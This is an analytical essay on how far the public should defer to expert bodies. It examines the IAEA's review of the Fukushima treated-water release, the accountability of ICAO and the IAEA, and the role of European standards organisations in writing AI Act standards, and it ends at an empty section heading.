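In April 2021 Japan's government decided to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station into the Pacific. Contaminated water had been accumulating there since the March 2011 accident. A filtering system called ALPS (Advanced Liquid Processing System) removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water itself. The plant's operator, TEPCO, dilutes the treated water with seawater before releasing it. The releases will take decades.

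After announcing this policy, Japan asked the IAEA to review its safety. According to the executive summary of the IAEA's report, the task was to assess whether the actions of TEPCO and the government were consistent with international safety standards. The agency also agreed to check their measurements before, during and after the release. Its Statute allows it to apply its standards to a country's nuclear activities at that country's request, so Japan had a large say in what the agency would examine. After a mission in November 2022, the IAEA wrote that it had tailored the review to safety, in line with Japan's request.

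The agency had considered the choice of method once before, in 2020, when it reviewed a Japanese government committee's comparison of releasing the water into the sea with releasing it as vapour. The agency judged both "technically feasible", according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry body, and called for everyone with a stake in the decision to be properly involved. Finding both options feasible does not show which is better, or whether a third option would be better than both.

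For the main review, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, set up a task force of agency staff and outside experts from 11 countries, including China, South Korea and the Marshall Islands. The outside experts served in a personal capacity and advised the agency, which was responsible for the conclusions. The task force assessed Japan against all three levels of the IAEA's standards, including Safety Guides, which the agency can issue without a vote of states.

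The IAEA published its report on 4 July 2023, after five review missions and six technical reports. The agency concluded that the plan was consistent with the relevant standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". TEPCO had estimated that people who fished near the plant and ate a lot of seafood would receive no more than about 0.00003 millisieverts a year. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year.

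Under the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals, an activity that creates radiation risks must produce an overall benefit, a test known as justification. The agency held that Japan's government was responsible for justifying the release. It said its review did not assess how the government had done so because Japan had asked for the review after making its decision. In his foreword to the report, Grossi called the release "a national decision" and wrote that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of that policy".

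This is a defensible division of labour, but the agency did not make it very clear. Grossi's disclaimer comes in the last paragraph of his foreword. The executive summary, which is all that many people will read, does not repeat it or mention justification. According to JAIF, Grossi also told Japanese officials that the report had "all elements necessary for Japan to make a decision" on the next stage. The report did not, because a government also needs to know whether the benefits of a release outweigh the harms.

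TEPCO began releasing treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi plant in August 2023. The dispute that followed was over whether the dose estimates were sound, whether the risk was acceptable, and who was entitled to decide.

### Whether the dose estimates were sound

The most serious scientific criticism came from five independent scientists whom the Pacific Islands Forum, a regional organisation that includes Australia and New Zealand, had appointed as advisers in 2022. They argued TEPCO had sampled too few tanks and measured too few radioactive substances to know what the water contained. They also thought TEPCO had not adequately studied how some of these substances might accumulate in sediment and marine life. They wanted Japan to postpone the release until it had better data.

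Specialists can answer objections of this kind, and Japan and the IAEA did engage with them. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists repeated meetings with the panel, four of them before their first formal dialogue, as well as six briefings for island governments and the Forum's staff. The IAEA had several laboratories analyse the same samples of treated water and concluded that TEPCO's measurements were accurate and precise. That did not fully answer the panel, because an accurate analysis of a sample does not show that the sample represents the rest of the tank. TEPCO's practice of mixing and testing each batch before release is a better answer, since people are exposed only to the water that leaves the site.

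Measurements since then have supported the estimates. For the fifteenth batch, in September 2025, TEPCO reported a tritium concentration of about 284 becquerels per litre after dilution. The limit in Japan's plan is 1,500, and the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is 10,000, as the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA report confirms safety of discharged Fukushima water* (2025) noted. By 2026, IAEA staff at the plant had checked the tritium in 19 batches and found it far below Japan's limits, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA backs Fukushima discharge*. In its fifth report since the release began, based on a mission in December 2025, the task force again found the release consistent with the standards.

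Checks by outside laboratories are more relevant to the panel's criticism, because tritium was not its main concern. By December 2025, IAEA officials and experts from laboratories in other countries, including China, had visited six times to take samples. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2026) reports that their results agreed with the IAEA's 2023 conclusions.

On the evidence so far, the IAEA was right about the doses. Measurements from the first three years cannot rule out slow accumulation over 30 years, but TEPCO's highest estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 30,000 for anyone to reach the public dose limit.

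### Whether the risk was acceptable

Someone who accepts that the doses are tiny has little reason to worry about their health but might still object to the release. The Forum's scientists suggested using the water to make concrete for structures that few people would touch, which would have kept much of the tritium on land while it decayed. Comparing that with release into the sea means weighing cost, delay and risks to workers against the wishes of people across the Pacific. Specialists can estimate most of these but have no special authority to decide how much each should count.

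Japanese fishing communities had an objection that evidence of a low radiation dose did not resolve. In 2015 the government and TEPCO had promised local fishing cooperatives that they would not dispose of the water without the understanding of those concerned. The national fisheries federation still opposed the release when it began. Fishers feared that customers would stop buying their catch whether or not it was safe, and China did ban all Japanese seafood on the first day of the release. The government set up funds to support the industry, thereby acknowledging that a release with negligible radiological impact could still do considerable harm.

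The IAEA acknowledged that the release had raised "societal, political and environmental concerns" and responded that its radiological impact would be negligible. That is a good answer to people who fear contaminated fish, but it does not address the objection of those who think the government broke a promise.

Expertise did help to expose weak arguments. Japan pointed out that some Chinese nuclear power stations release more tritium each year than Fukushima's annual cap of 22 trillion becquerels. China replied that water from normal reactors, unlike Fukushima's, has not touched melted fuel. That difference would matter if the ALPS treatment system left dangerous amounts of other substances in the water, but there is no sign of that in the measurements. Anyone who accepts the releases from normal reactors but rejects Fukushima's therefore needs a reason other than the radiation dose.

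### Who was entitled to decide

Japan answered that the water was on its territory and the decision was its own. Grossi agreed that it was a national decision. China's foreign ministry objected that the agency's limited mandate had prevented it from reviewing whether the release was justified, and that the Pacific belonged to everyone. Leaders of Pacific island states, where the United States, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons, wanted no release until all sides agreed it was safe.

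Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasised that the Forum's leaders had acknowledged the IAEA as the international authority on nuclear safety standards. The leaders could do so and still deny, without contradiction, that Japan should decide for them. Similarly, an expert on building regulations can confirm that a neighbour's extension will not fall down without settling whether the neighbour needed permission. The island governments eventually divided, and some, including Fiji's, accepted the IAEA's findings.

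South Korea's government carried out its own review and concluded in July 2023 that Japan's plan met international standards. Despite this agreement among official experts, the main opposition party campaigned against the release, and polls found that most South Koreans opposed it.

Governments can also use scientific doubt as cover for other aims. China agreed in September 2024 to take part in additional sampling of the water released from Fukushima, and in June 2025 it resumed seafood imports from most of Japan. In November 2025 it stopped them again during a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, although nothing had changed in the water.

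Still, Japan was not necessarily entitled to decide alone. Its taxpayers and electricity customers benefit from avoiding more expensive ways of dealing with the water, while some of the people who bear the remaining risk, however small, live in countries that had no vote. Majone thought societies could legitimately make delicate judgements about distribution only where people already had a lot in common. People around the Pacific do not form such a community, and modelling radiation doses more accurately would not change that.

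### When deference is justified

People who cannot check a dose model need other reasons to trust the experts who can. The Norwegian scholars Cathrine Holst and Anders Molander have proposed safeguards aimed at experts' conduct, their judgements and the conditions in which they work. Erik O. Eriksen, who studies unelected bodies in the EU, particularly emphasises whether these bodies can justify their decisions publicly. Majone likewise called a duty to give reasons necessary for accountability, because other experts, courts and the public can only challenge reasoning they can see.

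Several practical conditions follow from this work, and the Fukushima review met some much better than others.

| Condition | How it helps an outsider | The Fukushima review |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasoning | Other specialists can look for mistakes | The IAEA published its mission reports, its final report and monitoring data |
| Recorded dissent | Readers learn whether the experts agreed | The final report gave the agency's conclusions, not each expert's opinion |
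| Disclosed interests | Readers can allow for bias | The IAEA's Statute openly gives it the aim of expanding the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and Japan is one of its largest funders |
| Independent replication | Trust no longer depends on one organisation | Laboratories in several countries analysed samples |
| A clearly limited question | Readers know what the experts did not assess | The foreword called the release a national decision, but the executive summary omitted this |

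The lack of a record of dissent caused trouble almost immediately. The task force's Chinese member complained publicly that the IAEA had finished the report too hastily. Grossi told Reuters a few days after publication that one or two of the outside experts might have had concerns, though he stood by the science. Readers could not find out what those concerns were or how the agency had dealt with them. ICAO's drafting meetings have to record minority views, and the IAEA could have done the same. A government may then press its own national to dissent, but if dissenters have to publish their reasons, other specialists can at least judge whether the objection is scientific.

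Requiring experts to disclose their interests is usually more realistic than excluding everyone who has one. Most people who understand nuclear discharges have worked for a regulator, an operator or a government with a nuclear programme. A panel without any of them would be independent, but it would probably lack the expertise to do its job well.

Independent replication gives an outsider the best reason to defer, because laboratories in countries that distrust each other are unlikely to collude on a false result. Replication requires access, which Japan provided by allowing foreign laboratories to take samples. Outsiders cannot repeat a test if a company withholds the necessary evidence, as AI developers often can. Replication can also only check measurements. Agreement among five laboratories on the amount of tritium in seawater does not settle whether Japan should have released it there.

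Majone added the condition that elected governments must be able to overrule a regulator, openly and by a known procedure, and that this should be neither too easy nor too difficult. In Germany, the economics minister could approve a merger that the competition authority had blocked, but first had to obtain the opinion of another independent body. Ministers rarely overruled the authority, because everyone could see them interfering. By contrast, the EU's governments can change the status of the European Central Bank only by unanimously amending a treaty, and Majone thought a more satisfactory arrangement had been possible.

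ICAO is closer to the central bank in being hard to overrule, since 97 governments have to object in time to block a standard. In the Fukushima case, only Japan had the power to overrule the experts, and it could easily have done so by postponing the release despite a favourable report from the IAEA. The Marshall Islands had an expert on the task force but no power to postpone the release.

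## How decisions can be challenged, and whether better procedure is enough

A private person has even less power over an international standard than the Marshall Islands had over the Fukushima release. Suppose a woman living under a flight path cannot sleep because of aircraft that all meet ICAO's noise standard. She objects to the standard itself, but most ways of complaining are meant for cases where someone has broken a rule.

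| Route | Who can use it | Whether it reaches the content of a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Suing the organisation | Hardly anyone, because of immunity | No |
| Challenging the national rule | People and firms with enough at stake for a court to hear them | Partly, because a court can strike down the national rule but not the international one |
| Complaint by a member state | Governments | Rarely, because most disputes are about whether a state has kept the rules |
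| Internal oversight office | Staff and, in many cases, outsiders who report misconduct | No, only management |
| UN Joint Inspection Unit | Its inspectors and the UN bodies that ask for reviews | No, only management |

### Suing the organisation

A 1947 convention gives ICAO and the UN's other specialised agencies immunity from "every form of legal process" unless they expressly waive it. The IAEA has similar protection under a separate agreement. Immunity stops a host country from using its courts to control an organisation that belongs to all its members. If courts in Canada, where ICAO is based, could rewrite aviation standards, the other 192 members would have good reason to object.

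The convention also requires the agencies to provide a way to settle disputes over contracts and other private matters. This helps an unpaid supplier but not the woman under the flight path, because her complaint is about a public rule.

Human rights law has limited immunity only a little. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights let Germany uphold the European Space Agency's immunity against two contract workers, partly because they had other reasonable ways to pursue their claims. But in 2013 it held that the lack of an alternative does not by itself defeat immunity. Relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica had brought that case after trying to sue the UN for failing to protect the victims.

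*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* made it easier to sue international organisations in American courts, though the Indian farmers and fishers who brought the case lost. In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector lender, agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat. The farmers and fishers said the plant had ruined their water and catch. The IFC's own ombudsman criticised its supervision of the project but could not order a remedy, so the villagers sued in Washington. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that American law gives international organisations only the immunity of foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. The lower courts then ruled against the villagers because they decided that the case was essentially about conduct in India.

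The ruling would be little help against ICAO or the IAEA, because adopting a safety standard, unlike lending money, is almost certainly not a commercial activity. Even if ICAO had no immunity, the woman would have to show that it owed her a legal duty and that a stricter standard would have let her sleep.

### Challenging the national rule

National courts can review the domestic rules that implement an international standard, though legislation may limit what residents can claim. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Act 1982 generally prevents people from suing over noise from aircraft that fly at a reasonable height and comply with the air navigation rules. Those rules implement ICAO's annexes, so following them helps protect an airline from residents' noise claims.

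People living near Heathrow complained to the European Court of Human Rights about night flights. In *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003), the court held that the residents had not had an effective remedy in the British courts, because judicial review at the time was too narrow for judges to consider whether the extra noise was justified. But it also held that the government had struck a fair balance between the residents' sleep and the economy, and the flights continued.

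A challenge to a local rule can sometimes change an international body's behaviour. In 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because he had had no chance to answer the evidence. The court did not review the Security Council's decision, but governments could no longer rely on Europe to enforce the list, and in 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal.

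Kadi's case was easier to make because the rule named him. It is harder to argue that ICAO owed anyone a hearing before adopting a noise or emissions standard, since such standards don't single anyone out. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess technical agencies. The American states that wanted a stricter carbon dioxide limit for aircraft lost even though they could afford good lawyers and experts. A victory would have changed the American rule but not ICAO's.

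### Asking a government to complain

The woman could ask her government to take up her case, but it can refuse. If it agrees, it could go to the ICAO Council, which can decide disputes between states under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention if they concern the interpretation or application of the Convention and its annexes. This procedure would cover a claim that another country had ignored the noise standard, but not a claim that the standard was too weak. The Council would also be poorly placed to hear that second claim, because it would be judging its own standard.

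The Council first decided a case of this kind on its merits in May 2025, when it found Russia responsible for breaking international air law in the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, which killed 298 people. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in 2022, and Russia appealed the decision to the International Court of Justice. The victims' relatives obtained an official finding only because two governments pursued it for them, and the dispute was about a missile attack rather than a bad standard.

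A government that wants a stricter standard would do better to propose an amendment at ICAO or raise the matter in an IAEA review committee. Either route sends the complaint back to the specialists and governments that produced the standard, and may take years.

### Oversight offices and accountability audits

The internal oversight offices of ICAO and the IAEA audit spending, evaluate programmes and investigate misconduct. They could act if an official had taken a bribe to weaken the noise standard, but not if honest people had made it too weak.

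Several outside bodies have tried to measure how accountable international organisations are. The One World Trust, a British charity, scored 30 large organisations a year from 2006 to 2008: ten intergovernmental bodies, ten international non-governmental organisations and ten multinational companies. The four criteria were transparency, participation, evaluation and the handling of complaints (One World Trust, *Our Recent Projects*). Blagescu and Lloyd (2006), in *2006 Global Accountability Report*, described the project's aim as making organisations more accountable to the people they affect, which is a more demanding goal than accountability to member states.

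In 2007, the intergovernmental bodies did best on transparency and evaluation, the non-governmental organisations on participation, and the companies on complaints, according to GPPi's *One World Trust releases 2007 Global Accountability Report* (2007). In 2008 none of the 30 organisations scored above 80%, and most averaged 70% or less, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Global Accountability Report*.

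These scores measured written policies, not what happened to people who relied on them. Bretton Woods Project's *IFC accountability* (2009) reported that the IFC scored 76% in 2008, the year of the Gujarat loan, and did particularly well on complaints. The villagers later used the IFC's complaints process, and its own ombudsman criticized the IFC, but they still felt they had to sue.

The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), a small group of inspectors who examine management across the UN system, has published more recent evidence that covers both ICAO and the IAEA. Its *Review of accountability frameworks in the United Nations system organizations* (Lozinskiy, 2023) compared the accountability arrangements of 28 organisations with 24 benchmarks. The review drew on documents, questionnaires and interviews with officials, using evidence up to October 2022.

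The IAEA was ahead of ICAO on formal policy, having adopted an accountability framework in 2018 and updated it in 2021. ICAO still had no framework 11 years after the JIU had recommended one, though it said it was working on one. But ICAO published its internal audit and evaluation reports in full, while the IAEA published only summaries. The IAEA also lacked a statement on internal controls signed by its head. At both organisations, the external auditors were asked only to give an opinion on the financial statements, not to examine performance.

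A formal framework is therefore a poor guide to how much outsiders can see. It may not guide insiders much either, since Lozinskiy found that even some senior UN officials were not fully aware that their organisation had one. Two of the 28 organisations told the JIU they had carried out its recommendation to adopt a framework when they had no such document, which is a good reason to be careful with anything the organisations reported about themselves.

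The review's most useful finding is that none of the frameworks fully set out who answers to whom. Most covered the duties of staff to the head of the organisation and of the head to its governing body, and mentioned everyone else only in general terms. Lozinskiy's definition of affected people includes those whose health or surroundings suffer even though no programme was meant for them, which would cover the woman under the flight path. He urged every organisation, whatever its work, to give such people ways to report failings. Of the 17 organisations that answered a question about hotlines or email addresses for people affected by their projects, only two had a fully working one.

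Such a channel would help people report misconduct, but it would not let them contest a standard. The review assessed how organisations were managed, so an organisation could meet all 24 benchmarks and still adopt a noise limit too high for people to sleep well.

### What better procedure would change

Several reforms proposed in global administrative law bear more directly on the content of standards. The simplest is public notice and comment. ICAO could publish each draft when it consults governments and accept public comments over the same period. The IAEA already publishes its drafts and would only need to accept comments directly from the public. Both organizations would have more to read, but staff could answer similar comments together, as American agencies do. Access would be wider but still unequal, because airlines would probably send longer and better-researched comments than residents.

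Written reasons would do more to expose value judgements. For a noise standard, ICAO could publish the limits it considered, how many people each would have spared from disturbed sleep, what each would have cost airlines, and why it chose the one it did. Readers could then see how ICAO weighed sleep against cost. Stated reasons can be rationalisations, so outsiders also need the evidence behind them.

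An access-to-information policy can provide that evidence if it treats documents as public by default, lists the exceptions and allows appeals. The World Bank adopted such a policy in 2010, with outside experts to hear final appeals against some refusals. Campaigners who objected to the closed meetings of ICAO's environmental committee had nobody independent to appeal to.

### What an inspection panel can and cannot do

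The World Bank's Inspection Panel is the best-known model of independent review. The Bank created it in 1993 after an outcry over the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. Two or more people can complain if they believe that the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies. The panel's three members check whether the complaint is eligible and recommend whether to investigate, and the Bank's board decides. If the board approves, the panel visits the area, interviews people and reports its findings to the board. Bank managers respond with a plan to fix the problems. Panel members can never work for the Bank afterwards, so they have no prospect of a job there to influence their findings.

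The World Bank's Inspection Panel can embarrass the Bank, but it cannot award compensation or give orders to a government. In 1999 the Bank agreed to support a Chinese plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers to an area of Qinghai province used by Tibetan and Mongol herders. The panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies, including those on environmental assessment and indigenous peoples. China withdrew its request for the money in July 2000 and said it would pay for the scheme itself. The complaint kept the Bank out of the project, but it gave the herders no power over China.

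A similar panel at ICAO could have settled the organization's dispute with campaigners over whether the environmental committee's closed meetings broke ICAO's rules. It could also have checked whether staff had considered the comments on a draft. But it could not have ruled that a noise limit was too weak unless ICAO had already adopted a policy to judge the limit against, such as a target for protecting sleep. ICAO would also have to decide who could complain, because a standard affects far more people than a dam does.

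A sensible compromise would let the panel send a standard back to the Council and ask for better reasons, but not write a new one. The specialists and states would still decide, but they would have to defend their decision to someone who had no part in making it.

### Whose procedure, and whose public

Carol Harlow, a British scholar of public law, questioned such reforms in 2006, arguing that a universal set of administrative principles would be hard to identify and not especially desirable. Administrative law is largely a Western invention, she wrote, and exporting it could favour Western interests and burden developing countries. Notice and comment, for instance, suits places with many lawyers and well-funded lobby groups. Harlow was also wary of moving power from politicians to judges. Her objection is stronger against a single code for every organisation than against publishing a draft,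 because governments can still ignore the public's comments.

The Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni made a related argument in 2005 on behalf of weak states. He thought global administrative law could help people resist unjust rules, but could also make those rules look respectable without changing their substance. A poor country may have the right to comment on every ICAO draft but lack the engineers to read them. A procedure that guarantees reasoned answers to comments would not help a country that lacks the means to write them. Paying for its experts might do more than any right of review.

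Nico Krisch, who helped to develop global administrative law, doubted that its supporters could avoid asking which public matters. *Doomed aspiration of pure instrumentality* (Rached, 2014) quotes him as writing that many institutions are in part "accountable to the wrong constituencies". An organisation might answer to national publics, to the community of states or to a global public, and these can want different things. People near airports want quieter aircraft, for example, while a country building up its first airline may want cheap ones. A notice-and-comment procedure would collect both views but would not settle which should prevail. Krisch preferred to leave such conflicts open, so that national and international bodies could keep challenging one another.

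Rached argues more broadly that global administrative law relies largely on due process and will be easy to manipulate unless its supporters also defend larger political ideals, however controversial. Without those ideals, an organisation can adopt the procedures that suit it and claim to be accountable. ICAO's incomplete summaries of Council decisions are consistent with this concern.

### Disregard

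One answer to Rached is that the procedures should serve an ideal of equal regard for everyone a decision affects, as Stewart (2014) argued in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*. In practice, he wrote, global regulators give more weight to powerful states and well-organised businesses than to weakly organised groups and vulnerable individuals, a problem he called "disregard". Disregard also affects which organisations exist, since there are strong ones to promote trade and investment, while those that protect people and the environment tend to be weak.

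Stewart used a strict definition of accountability, much like Grant and Keohane's, and found only five mechanisms that met it: elections, control by superiors, control by supervisors, control by funders, and legal review. Most global bodies have no elections, and the three forms of control mostly benefit the members and funders who already have influence. Stewart considered legal review the most promising form of accountability for disregarded groups where governments run the organisation, but immunity makes such review hard to obtain at ICAO and the IAEA.

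Stewart was more hopeful about transparency, participation without a vote, and the duty to give reasons. These do not count as accountability under his definition, because nobody can use them to impose a penalty. But many more people can use them, and they can work well together. He did not expect powerful members to give disregarded groups a vote. He noted that non-governmental organisations had sometimes done better by founding their own regulators, such as those that certify products as environmentally sound. That would not work for aircraft noise, because airlines would have little reason to care whether residents certified their planes.

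Zaring (2014), in *Response to Richard Stewart, “Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance”*, used aircraft safety to ask how serious the problem was. Manufacturers, engineers and regulators, almost all from 12 countries, make the rules, and he asked why that was not enough. Passengers have little interest in rules on aircraft construction as long as the results are good, and they seldom comment on the US aviation regulator's proposals, although they have a right to. Zaring feared that adding procedure on behalf of people who do not want it could "ossify" a kind of international cooperation that works.

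He is probably right about standards for wing strength. His argument is much weaker for noise and emissions, where some of the people affected have spent years asking to take part. It also depends on good results, which somebody outside the industry has to be able to check.

Reforms can cause delay, but how much depends on the reform. IAEA standards are already slow to develop with hardly any direct public participation, so participation does not explain that delay. Publishing a draft or the reasons for a decision adds little time, whereas a right to challenge every technical amendment in court could add years. ICAO could reserve independent review for standards that involve a large conflict between interests and exempt minor matters such as chart symbols.

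### A test that goes beyond procedure

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a broader test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought state consent was too weak a test, since many governments do not represent their people, and that requiring global democracy was unrealistic. Their test still required the continuing consent of democratic states, but added conditions about what an institution does.

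An institution should be minimally acceptable morally, meaning it must not persist in serious injustices such as violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that people could not get without it, and its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do much better without unreasonable burdens. It also needs integrity, so its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane treated these conditions as matters of degree, so the more fully an institution meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

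Outsiders cannot apply this test without reliable information, so the institution must also be open to criticism from scientists, journalists and campaigners. They should be able to question its goals and whom it answers to, as well as whether it has followed its rules.

A harmful standard would pass a purely procedural test if ICAO had published the draft, answered every comment and allowed a review. Buchanan and Keohane would also ask how the standard affected people and whether another feasible arrangement would have served them better. Their test can also be more lenient, because an organisation with little public participation can pass if it does a great deal of good and lets outsiders check its work.

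ICAO's work on aircraft safety does well by this test, because common rules bring large benefits and it is hard to think of a feasible replacement that would bring more. Its environmental work does worse, because secrecy damages the integrity of an organisation that calls itself transparent and keeps critics from the information they need. The IAEA is more open, though its unpublished audits are a weakness.

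The test has weaknesses. Nobody can observe how aviation would fare under a rival to ICAO, and an established organisation can always say that the alternatives are unrealistic. Buchanan and Keohane also gave no formula for weighing great benefits against poor integrity. An institution that is legitimate by their test can still make mistakes, so the woman under the flight path might have to accept ICAO's right to set a noise limit even if she could show that the limit was wrong.

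## How consensus standards organisations do the same work

Someone who thinks ICAO's noise limit is too weak can at least ask her government to raise the issue with other governments. It is less clear whom she should ask about a private body's standard. The EU's AI Act will rely on such standards for much of its detail, including how thoroughly a company must test a recruitment tool for bias before selling it. The committee writing them, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, which answer to national standards bodies rather than governments.

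### From proposal to vote at ISO and the IEC

ISO has more than 170 members, each the main standards body in its country. Some are private associations, like Germany's DIN, and others are state agencies, like Ireland's NSAI. A company or charity cannot join ISO directly, so it joins a committee of its national body, which chooses the country's experts and decides how the country will vote. The IEC works in much the same way, and the two organisations write AI standards together.

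A new standard normally starts with a proposal from a national body. Two-thirds of the countries that vote in the relevant committee must approve it, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to supply experts. Requiring experts stops committees from starting work that nobody will do. It also means that a problem that mainly affects countries with few engineers to spare may never get a standard.

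A working group then writes the draft. Its members serve in a personal capacity, like the members of ICAO's panels, although their employers usually pay for their time. Once the committee has settled on a text, ISO's national members have 12 weeks to vote and comment on it, and many post the draft online for public comment. If the committee makes technical changes in response, a final draft goes to a second, eight-week vote.

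A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 participating countries voted and nobody else did, 11 votes against would block it. ISO does not count abstentions or votes against that lack technical reasons. Requiring technical reasons makes it harder for a country to obstruct a standard out of commercial spite, but it also means that a country with a moral objection has to put it in technical terms.

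### What counts as consensus

ISO, the IEC, CEN and CENELEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity.

The definition protects minorities better than a simple majority would, because a company that fills a working group with its own staff cannot outvote everyone else. But it leaves the chair to judge whether an issue is substantial and whether the objectors are an important part of those concerned. Opposition also has to be sustained, which takes money. A large manufacturer can send someone to every meeting for four years to repeat an objection. A consumer group that shares one expert among five committees may have to drop the point, and the minutes will then record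 agreement.

### How the European route differs

CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries and follow similar stages: a draft, a public enquiry, a formal vote and ratification. In the annex to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC describe the enquiry as open to all interested parties "via the members". A citizen must therefore comment through a national standards body, much as comments on an IAEA draft must go through a government.

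The European vote gives large countries more weight. A standard needs the support of at least 55% of the national bodies that vote, and the supporters' countries must contain at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. EU governments use the same two thresholds when they vote on most legislation. The resemblance is only formal, because a minister who votes for a law can lose office over it, while hardly anyone outside the industry knows who runs the national standards body.

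European standards also have more force than international ones. A country can ignore an ISO standard, but every member of CEN and CENELEC must publish a new European standard as its own national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards, even if it voted against the new one. National standards bodies in Europe cannot file a difference, as governments can at ICAO.

### The WTO's six principles

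Trade law favours regulations based on international standards, so it matters which texts qualify. In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for writing such standards.

| Principle | What it asks of a standards body |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Make work programmes, proposals and final results easy to find, and leave time for written comments |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination |
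| Impartiality and consensus | Give everyone a meaningful chance to contribute, and do not favour any supplier, country or region |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to real regulatory and market needs, without distorting competition |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting other bodies' standards |
| Development dimension | Find practical ways to help developing countries take part |

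Trade officials wrote these principles to stop countries from using standards against one another's exporters. A body can satisfy "openness" by admitting every country's standards organisation, even if it excludes the public, and it can satisfy "transparency" without publishing minutes or the names of participants.

The European Commission nevertheless cites the principles when asked about democratic control. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying in Brussels, asked the Commission whether a process with no public minutes or list of participants was accountable enough. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) began by noting that transparency was one of the WTO's principles and part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, then explained why the minutes and the list would stay private.

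### How a private text gains legal effect

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets welfare benefits. It states them in general terms, requiring, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators setting essential requirements and leaving the technical details to harmonised standards.

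The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and issued an amended request in 2025. The two organisations gave the work to JTC 21, which they had set up in June 2021. Once JTC 21 finishes a standard and the national bodies approve it, the Commission will assess it and decide whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, which would create the presumption of compliance.

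Companies are free to comply in other ways. But the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter Teresa Anjinho sent to the Commission in September 2025, points out that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance. Without a standard, a small company would have to invent its own tests and persuade a regulator that they were good enough.

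The same letter observes that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. Measurement cannot settle whether four percentage points is too much, or whether a company should accept more mistakes overall to close the gap, just as it cannot settle the acceptable rate of collisions between aircraft. A standard can set one threshold for all companies, or it can require only that each company choose and document its own.

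Defining "risk" also involved a choice of this kind. ISO and the IEC already had a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, and the Commission considered whether it could satisfy part of the Act. The Commission decided it could not, because the standard mainly addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission caught this mismatch, but the example also suggests that committees drawn largely from industry can produce a competent standard that protects organisations when it should protect the public.

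### Two judgments on private standards

A dispute over crushed stone was the first case in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide what a harmonised standard was. James Elliott Construction, an Irish building company, had built a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked. The stone under the floors contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The company paid for repairs and sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard, which was the national version of a harmonised European standard, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the European standard.

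In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard. Although a private body had written it, the standard formed part of EU law because it implemented EU legislation and had legal effects once the Official Journal had published its reference. The court also noted that the Commission had to subject the standards organisations' work to "detailed monitoring". The ruling did not turn the standard into an ordinary law, however, and the Irish courts still had to decide under their own rules whether the supplier had broken the contract.

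If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying, but standards bodies normally sell their texts. ISO/IEC 42001 costs around 200 Swiss francs, a trivial expense for a bank but a more significant one for a small company that needs a dozen standards or a journalist who wants to check one sentence. In 2018 the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect CEN's commercial interests.

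The Court of Justice annulled the refusal in March 2024. It held that citizens must be able to know the law that applies to them, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. It did not settle the copyright question, so the ruling did not abolish copyright in standards. The court also did not address standards with no role in EU law, which ISO, the IEC and the national bodies can still sell.

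Even so, it threatens these organisations' funding, since many harmonised standards are based on ISO or IEC texts. Later in 2024, ISO and the IEC challenged the Commission's release of such standards in the EU's General Court. Their concern is reasonable, because if sales fall, somebody else has to pay for editing, translation and meetings, most likely governments and the companies that already supply most of the experts. Raising participation fees to cover the loss would make it more expensive to influence the standards, even as reading them became cheaper.

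Legislators may settle the matter for future standards. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would write free access into law and create dedicated online repositories, according to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to examine it.

### Who sits on JTC 21

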